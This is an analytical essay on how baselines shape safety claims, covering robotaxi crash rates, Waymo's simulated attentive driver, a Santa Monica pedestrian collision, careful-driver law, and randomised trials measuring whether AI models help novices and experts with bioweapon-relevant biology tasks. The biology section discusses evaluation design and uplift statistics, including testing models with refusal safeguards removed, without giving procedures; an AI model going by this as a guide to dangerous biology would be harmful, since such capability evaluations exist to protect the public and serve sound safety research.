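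The 800,000-mile figure was partly a guess. Electrek (2026) said it had extrapolated the figure from a single disclosure of about 500,000 miles through November, while Fortune gave 700,000 for the same period. NHTSA requires crash reports but not mileage. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators urged the agency to require both, along with the methods behind any public safety claim. They noted that NHTSA regards its crash reports as an early warning of defects and did not design them for comparing companies.

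Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. In July it announced that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The crash reports that Motorhead compiled from NHTSA include three driverless crashes in May and three in June, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as notable.

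By the end of September, Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. The table compares that rate with several rates for human drivers. The rates for ordinary streets are the national passenger-car rates that Waymo's researchers calculated.

| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| US average, police-reported | 2.0 | 6 times |
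| Ordinary streets, police-reported | 4.1 | 2.9 times |
| Tesla's average for minor collisions | 4.4 | 2.7 times |
| US average, with unreported crashes | 5.0 | 2.4 times |
| Ordinary streets, with unreported crashes, lower estimate | 8.9 | 1.3 times |
| Ordinary streets, with unreported crashes, higher estimate | 19.8 | 0.6 times |

The first row is the least fair to Tesla because it includes easy freeway miles and appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which makes human drivers look safer. The last row is the most generous to Tesla and relies on the least certain correction. The most relevant baseline would be human drivers on the same Austin streets, using only crashes that a person would have reported. That would require someone to sort Tesla's crashes by severity, as IIHS did for Waymo's. With only 24 crashes, random variation alone also means Tesla's underlying rate could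 be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million.

The fleet's crash rate per mile appears to have fallen, although Motorhead treats a jump from three crashes a month to nine in August and six in September as a sign that the cars are getting worse. If the fleet had driven about 380,000 miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, it drove roughly 1.6 million miles in the ten weeks between, and its crash rate fell by about half.

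Even after the safety monitors were removed, employees sometimes drove the cars remotely. They were doing so in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 22, though Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. These crashes count when measuring the risk to passengers, because the remote drivers are part of the service. They are weaker evidence of how well the software drives, although in four of the five the software had stopped or could not continue by itself.

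### Average drivers and good drivers

Suppose that impaired drivers do 5% of a city's driving and crash 23 times per million miles, while everyone else crashes 3 times. The average is 4. A driverless car that crashes 3.5 times per million miles crashes less often than the average but more often than an unimpaired driver.

If the cars replaced all driving in the city, crashes would fall by 12.5%. At a billion miles a year, that would prevent 500 crashes a year, which would still happen if the cars were kept off the road until they matched sober drivers. This is the best argument for using the average driver as the baseline when the aim is to reduce deaths and injuries, because victims of drunk drivers count as much as other crash victims.

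The argument assumes that the cars replace good and bad drivers in proportion. Crashes on the replaced miles would rise by 17% if only sober people switched, but fall by 85% if only impaired drivers did. Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year depends on an even stronger assumption. According to Reuters, it assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

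A good driver is the better baseline for judging how well the machine drives. In the invented city, the car is safer than the average driver only because some people drive drunk, which a computer can't do. The average is also the wrong baseline for a sober person deciding whether to let the car drive, because switching would raise that person's risk.

A low crash rate can also hide a particular fault. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that decisions about whether automated vehicles are safe enough should include regulatory, legal and ethical questions. Koopman notes that regulators can demand a recall for one dangerous behaviour even if a vehicle's overall crash rate is acceptable. FSD has already been recalled for this reason, and NHTSA is investigating dozens of cases in which cars using it ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic.

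## Modelled drivers in crash reconstruction and in law

The data needed to remove drunk and distracted drivers from crash statistics mostly don't exist. Excluding them is easier in a simulation, because the designers decide how the human driver behaves. They can put that driver and an automated car into the same emergency and compare the results.

Waymo's simulated driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one brakes or swerves urgently. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON to replay fatal crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They say that no such driver exists in the human population, because real people are not always attentive.

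### How the model driver reacts

Response time is the hardest part to model. In a laboratory, researchers can switch on a light and time how long someone takes to press a pedal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to "start the clock". If a car at a junction creeps forward and then pulls out, the other driver's response time could be measured from either movement.

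Waymo's researchers measure response time from the moment something first contradicts what a driver would expect. For each type of conflict, they write down an initial expectation (the oncoming car will wait before turning) and a surprising alternative (it will turn across the driver's path). People then follow written guidelines to mark when the evidence for the alternative begins and when it is complete. A statistical model predicts the response time from the interval between these two points. Its data come from real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road.

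According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark in its own tests and adjusts its strictness by choosing the response time. This is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of attentive drivers.

After the response time, the model driver brakes. Its deceleration grows by 30 m/s² each second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², so it reaches full braking in about 0.28 seconds. The simulation also tests braking while swerving left and while swerving right, with limits based mainly on how sharply people steer in near-crashes. It discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits a kerb. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a newer kind of model, which keeps revising its braking and steering as events unfold, as people do.

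NIEON covers only the emergency. Until then, the simulated car drives exactly as Waymo's software would drive it. The model driver then takes over at the same speed and in the same place. This limit is practical because, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains, predicting what road users do in the short time around a conflict is more feasible than modelling their behaviour over long periods.

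### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo published an earlier version of the crash study in 2022. That version began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results. Scanlon and colleagues then excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph or happened in places that had changed too much, which left 72. They ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with Waymo's software.

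In 52 simulations, Waymo's car replaced the driver who had made the initial mistake, such as running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes because it didn't make that mistake. In the other 39 simulations, it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| Result when Waymo's car had to respond | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Avoided the crash without urgent braking or steering | 20 |
| Avoided it with urgent braking or steering | 12 |
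| Crashed despite urgent braking or steering | 4 |
| Was hit from behind and could do nothing | 3 |

The original drivers are a poor baseline here. They avoided none of these crashes because drivers who avoided a similar crash never entered the records. Comparing Waymo's car with NIEON, the model driver, removes this bias. In the 16 simulations that required urgent action, the model driver avoided 10 crashes and Waymo's car avoided 12. The model driver eliminated 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's car eliminated 93%, so the model driver left more than twice as much risk.

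The difference in crashes avoided comes from only two cases, and Waymo's employees ran both sides of the comparison in Waymo's simulator. But Waymo's car clearly avoided more crashes because it reacted earlier. All six crashes that the model driver failed to avoid involved someone turning left across its path, and in three of them the model had not begun to brake or steer before impact. The risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's car in all six.

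In one of the six, the model driver did worse than the real driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's car approached at the limit, so the model driver did too, and it could not brake in time to bring its impact speed below that of the original crash. A baseline built this way partly depends on the system it is used to judge, because the modelled attentive human approaches a junction too fast whenever Waymo's car does.

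The same feature can also hide Waymo's strengths. Its car avoided 20 crashes by driving in a way that kept it out of the emergency, and the comparison with NIEON does not count any of them in Waymo's favor.

### A child hit near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, released preliminary facts in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite direction, passed in front of that car and crossed quickly into the Waymo car's path. She reported minor injuries.

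Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

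A rough calculation with NIEON's braking figures shows how much the comparison depends on the model's response time. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 2.1 metres, and slowing to 6 mph takes about 4.1. If Waymo's car brakes as the model driver does, it must have started braking about 2 metres earlier, which is a quarter of a second at 17 mph. An attentive driver who responded that much faster than the model would have done as well as Waymo's car.

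Changing the approach speed matters even more. The next table uses the same reflexes and braking for the model driver, the same car position when the girl appears, and a response time between half a second and one second.

| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit at the crash site | About 25 mph |
| 17 mph, as in Waymo's comparison | About 14 mph |
| 15 mph | About 7 to 9 mph |
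| 10 mph | Stops in time |

The table also assumes that the girl is in the way no matter when the car arrives. But she had crossed most of the car's width when the area around its right headlight hit her, so a slower car might have missed her even without stopping.

An attentive driver who had slowed to 10 mph because children were nearby would therefore have done better than Waymo's car, and one who drove at the limit would have done much worse. Waymo's comparison leaves out both drivers, because it starts when the girl appears and gives the imagined human the speed Waymo's software had chosen. This method resembles external regret, which changes the learner's latest action but keeps the consequences of its earlier ones. The comparison is a reasonable test of how well the car reacted, but it can't show whether a careful driver would have hit her.

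Federal investigators are examining how the car approached the scene as well as how it reacted. NHTSA (2026), the road safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". According to its notice, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the agency will examine whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car can easily accelerate from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so the known speed does not show that Waymo's car broke the 15 mph limit.

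Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account does not determine a probable cause, and a November 9 Reuters report, carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

That report mainly concerns a separate NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency is examining whether a software update failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A model like NIEON cannot help assess this behaviour, because the comparison begins only in an emergency, and there is none unless a child steps out.

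### The careful driver in law

Laws for automated cars often use an imagined driver too, but one who is careful before an emergency as well as during it. British law already judges human drivers this way. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Someone who races past a school at drop-off time can therefore commit an offence without hitting anyone.

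UN Regulation 157 applies this idea to automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed within a lane on a motorway. It gives exact conditions for some situations. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the automated car must avoid a crash with a vehicle that cuts in front if certain conditions are met, one of which is that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations without a specific rule, the car must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

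An appendix gives numerical values for this driver. After noticing that another vehicle is drifting out of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the vehicle cutting in, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash, and uses up more than half of it before starting to brake. If the gap is smaller, the crash counts as one that a careful driver could not have prevented.

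*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON brakes similarly but can also swerve. It reaches full braking in less than half the time, so it is the more demanding baseline in that respect.

A later amendment to the regulation added another model, based on fuzzy logic, in which the driver can brake gently as a risk develops. This driver avoids some crashes that would happen to a driver who waits until the danger is clear, so the choice of model changes which crashes count as unavoidable, much as slowing to 10 mph does in the Santa Monica example.

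The UN's vehicle standards forum has since extended the careful-driver standard beyond lane keeping. On June 24, 2026, it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and says it covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

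Manufacturers also have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using a structured argument backed by evidence, called a safety case. They must also monitor and report how the system performs on the road, which can reveal problems that simulated emergencies don't include, such as cars that pass school buses.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two baselines. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. An investigator could apply the first aim to a single crash, or a statistician could compare the vehicles' crash rates with those of careful drivers, if the drivers' rates could be measured. The second aim concerns total harm on the roads, so testing it requires an estimate of what that harm would be without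 the vehicles.

### Rules about total risk

Other standards allow some avoidable crashes as long as the total falls. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that automated driving should be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition it called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, technically unavoidable risks are not a reason to keep the cars off the road. The rule does not specify which human drivers to compare against, so the driverless car in the previous section's invented city would pass against the average driver but fail against an unimpaired one.

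The railway principle GAMAB also concerns total risk. In the European railway standard EN 50126, the baseline is an equivalent existing system, and "globally" in the principle's name means that a new system may be worse in one respect if it is better enough in others to compensate. A new metro could have one more death a year on its platforms if it had two fewer in collisions. For driverless taxis, as for the shuttle in the first section, the result can depend on whether human drivers or a rival company's vehicles count as the existing system.

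| Standard | Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | Individual situations |
| UN Regulation 185 | Competent and careful driver | How the system drives, with monitoring on the road |
| British Act, first aim | Careful and competent drivers | Individual crashes or crash rates |
| British Act, second aim | British roads without the vehicles | Total harm |
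| German ethics commission | Human driving | Total harm |
| GAMAB | Equivalent existing system | Total risk |

Scanlon and colleagues similarly distinguish between judging a system's overall performance and judging single events, and say the relationship between the two is unclear. Suppose that driverless cars kill 40 people a year on journeys where human drivers would have killed 100, and that a careful driver would have avoided 10 of the 40 deaths. The cars would meet the German standard but perform worse than a careful driver in those 10 cases. Conversely, if cheap driverless taxis doubled the amount of traffic, total deaths could rise even though no careful driver could have prevented any of the taxis' crashes.

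## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Nobody can put a careful driver into a crash that has already happened, so analysts have to model one. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make biological weapons can observe their baseline directly. They recruit volunteers, give some of them an AI system as well as the internet and the others only the internet, and set everyone the same task. Uplift is the difference in results:

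uplift = average score with AI − average score without AI

These trials randomly assign volunteers to work with AI or, in the control arm, without it. The two arms should therefore be equally able on average, and a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the AI. Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference. To keep the work safe, the volunteers either write plans that nobody carries out or practise on low-risk materials.

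Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the internet as its baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to AI. Its trials also remove the safeguards that make Claude refuse dangerous requests, so they measure how much the model could help someone who got past those safeguards. That may be much more than it would help an ordinary user.

### Plans on paper

In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI asked 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, how someone might create a biological threat. Graders scored their answers on a 10-point scale. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, and completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

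Anthropic's trials in 2025 were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven AI companies, describes groups of 8 to 10 contractors who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The survey listed no uplift trial for the other six companies, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In a group of eight, however, one person scoring 80% instead of 20% raises the average by 7.5 percentage points.

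In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no experience with weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, averaged 4.3 failures. Their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet.

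Ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 failures. In an earlier trial, ten people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's upgrade from 4.5 to 4.6 made the model less helpful, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and groups of ten can easily differ by chance. Random assignment protects comparisons within a trial, but not between trials.

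Anthropic had decided to regard the result as notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, an absolute standard that does not depend on the control arm. The same protocols therefore support different conclusions depending on the baseline. Mythos Preview helped significantly compared with the internet, but even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so all of them fell well short of one that could work.

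### Questions answered on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Ten people without a science background took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and mostly did one longer programming task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could switch between several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

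Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. It divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly 3.4 times its starting level.

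For some of the tests, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Experts, no AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

On the virology test, novices with AI scored more than five times as high as novices without it, but only 1.25 times as high as the experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their baseline reflects quick answers and probably understates what they could do with more time.

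The AI models also took the tests by themselves. On the human pathogen test they averaged 41.1%, almost exactly what novices scored with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult AI. By this baseline the novices were a hindrance, because they often failed to get the models' best answers or recognise them.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, not a meaningful difference. Everyone had received the published paper that explains the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read for the answer rather than search for it. The internet plus the right paper is a much stronger baseline than the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker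 evidence than the others.

### Work in a laboratory

Knowing the right answer doesn't mean that someone can carry out the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to carry out a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. The outcome measured was whether the bacteria produced the intended protein.

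On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time. Even if nobody without AI had succeeded, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports one further success among those without AI, which would bring their total to two, but it gives the total as three.

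The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide any benefit from AI. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because AI can't raise the success rate much if most people succeed without it. A much larger trial soon had the opposite problem, in that almost nobody in either arm could finish the task.

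*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

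The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The virus they used cannot replicate by itself. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm of the trial each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues chose the main endpoint before the trial began. A participant had to complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The one-sided P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

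### Three ways to read Active Site's result

The full workflow is the hardest measure and the closest to what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues also compared results on single tasks and on the steps within them, and combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
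| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Combined estimate, three core tasks | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Combined estimate, a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

In the first row, AI may have slightly hindered participants, while in the third it significantly helped them grow cells. The second and third rows concern the same task and differ only in whom they count. The second includes people who dropped out and treats them as having failed, while the third covers only the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions. The third row's result calls for a little caution, because the researchers tested several tasks in two groups of participants, which raises the chance of a lucky result. But people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner,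 which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The results for the other tasks were mixed. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, 18% of people with AI produced the virus, compared with 12% of the control arm. For assembling DNA, the figures were 16% with AI and 18% without. The AI models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for that task, and novices could not spot the mistakes.

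The results look better for AI when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the AI arm completed each step, except for the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary puts this at 16 out of 17 steps.) However, the 21 favorable results are far from independent, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step. If AI merely persuaded more people to start, the AI arm could be ahead at every step.

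The combined estimate comes from a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. For a typical task, it estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues carried out this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than an endpoint they had chosen in advance.

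Active Site attributes the disagreement between the measures to the small number of people who finished everything. With only about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The task figures support this explanation. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each arm would have managed both. Four did in one arm and five in the other, which suggests that the same few able people succeeded at everything. The result for the full workflow therefore depends heavily on which arm those people happened to be in.

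The 5.2% figure is the relevant one for judging whether a novice with the AI of 2025 could do the whole job in eight weeks, and that judgment doesn't require a control arm. The comparison with 6.6% is too imprecise to show whether AI made a difference. The combined estimate is a better guide to how much AI helped, but it describes an average task, and an attacker would have to succeed at every task.

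### "No difference shown" and "no difference"

AI made no statistically significant difference in Active Site's trial, but that doesn't mean it had no effect. For the full workflow, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the control arm's success rate was 6.6%, the interval includes anything from AI lowering the rate to under 2% to AI raising it to 17%.

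Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, many more than did. They calculate that, at the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the trial would have had a 27% chance of missing the effect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require roughly 330 people in each arm, more than four times as many as took part.

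To show that AI makes no difference, researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. If policymakers would ignore any increase below 1.5-fold, for example, none of the intervals in the table would qualify. The combined estimate does make a large effect, of more than about 2.6-fold on a typical task, unlikely.

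In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial's results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 27.0% success with AI and 12.0% without. The first figure was clearly too high, since a true rate above about 13% is hard to reconcile with 4 successes out of 77. But the forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters therefore misjudged how hard the work was, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much AI would help.

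Their error also shows why a real control arm is worth the expense. If Active Site had tested only people with AI and used the forecasters' 12.0% as the baseline, a success rate of 5.2% would have suggested that AI more than halved people's chances. Experts also greatly underestimated how many people would learn to grow cells without AI.

A post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The post also warns that a trial can underestimate what AI could do, because it measures how well people perform with the model while they are still learning to use it. For example, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine. This may not have mattered much, since neither uploading more images nor using AI more predicted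 success at growing cells.

Other features of the trial could make novices look more capable than they would be outside it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to arrange everything. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The result applies to the AI of mid-2025, which several generations of stronger models have since replaced. METR notes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that companies released four new leading models while it was under way. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper automated tests that companies run on each new model are still a good guide. If a trial shows that a company's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them, unless it has already let people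 download the model.

### Experts as the baseline

Active Site's trial compared novices only with other novices. Whether novices are the right group to study depends on who is likely to cause harm. A novice may be so far from succeeding that even a large improvement leaves the chance of success tiny, while an expert may need help with only one missing skill.

In an invented example, 10,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and AI triples it, raising the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.3. Twenty experts each have a 5% chance, and AI raises it to 7.5%, increasing their expected number from 1 to 1.5. AI multiplies the novices' chance by 3 and the experts' by only 1.5, but it adds more than twice as many successes among the experts. This is the main argument for putting expert uplift first, but it depends on how many people try. With 100,000 novices instead of 10,000,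 AI would add 2 successes among them, four times as many as among the experts.

OpenAI's 2024 trial fits the argument, since the experts gained more than the students, though the differences could have been due to chance. METR regards trials with teams of experts as essential for assessing the least likely and most destructive kinds of misuse. It says these trials are hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer supervision.

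Anthropic's recent tests have moved towards experts, but most have no control group. In April 2026, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan would work. They found no plan that the model had helped with a lot and that was also likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those for earlier models, so the baseline was their memory of the previous generation of AI.

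In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Only a parallel chemistry test had a control arm, with seven chemists using the model and three using the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift for the seven over the three.

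Another exercise used experts with AI as the baseline. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three expert pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

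When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and a newer model, the experts came out slightly ahead. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also reports that graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from experts.

These exercises test whether a generalist with AI can match an expert with AI. They do not show how much AI helped either of them, because every pair had it. Interpreting the results also requires assuming that the experts would have beaten the generalists if neither had AI, which is likely but nobody tested it on this task. If the two would have done equally well anyway, a tie would provide no evidence about the model.

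Anthropic relied instead on people's opinions about what would have happened without AI. Graders in the June exercise estimated that producing the plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, averaging 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average implies the pairs were about 36 times as fast with AI. In the September exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

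Active Site's trial gives a reason to be cautious about such opinions. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. At least one group's opinion therefore became less accurate. People in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

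Anthropic also asks experts to rate the uplift its models provide on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Each expert works on a different scenario and has to imagine doing it without AI, so the scores can differ even if the model performs equally well for all of them.

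In August 2026, Anthropic described significant uplift as giving an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is a post-AI baseline because "anywhere else" includes other companies' AI models, but the control groups in Anthropic's trials had only the internet.

### When the control arm has AI too

A control arm that is supposed to have only the internet can easily end up with AI, because search engines now answer many questions with it. Suppose that 40% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% succeed without it, a true difference of 20 percentage points. If a share c of the control arm effectively has AI, that arm's success rate becomes c × 40% + (1 − c) × 20%. Subtracting this from 40% gives

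measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

With c = 0.4, the control arm succeeds 28% of the time and the measured difference is 12 percentage points instead of 20. The ratio of the two arms' success rates falls from 2 to 1.43. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller difference, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6²).

"Effectively" matters because someone who glances at one AI answer a week does not get the full benefit. The formula also assumes that the people who use AI are typical of the control arm. If they are mostly people who would have failed without it, the measured difference shrinks further.

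People in the AI arm who ignore the AI have the same effect. If they make up a share d of that arm, the factor becomes 1 − c − d. With c = 0.05 and d = 0.20, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 15. In Active Site's trial, some people hardly used AI, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process.

The trials differ in how they kept AI away from the control arm:

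| Trial | How the researchers kept AI out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet only | Some participants could have used a chatbot unnoticed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Only basic internet resources" | Small groups, so one rule-breaker matters |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Non-AI sources only, with observers in the laboratory | The observers were mainly there for safety |
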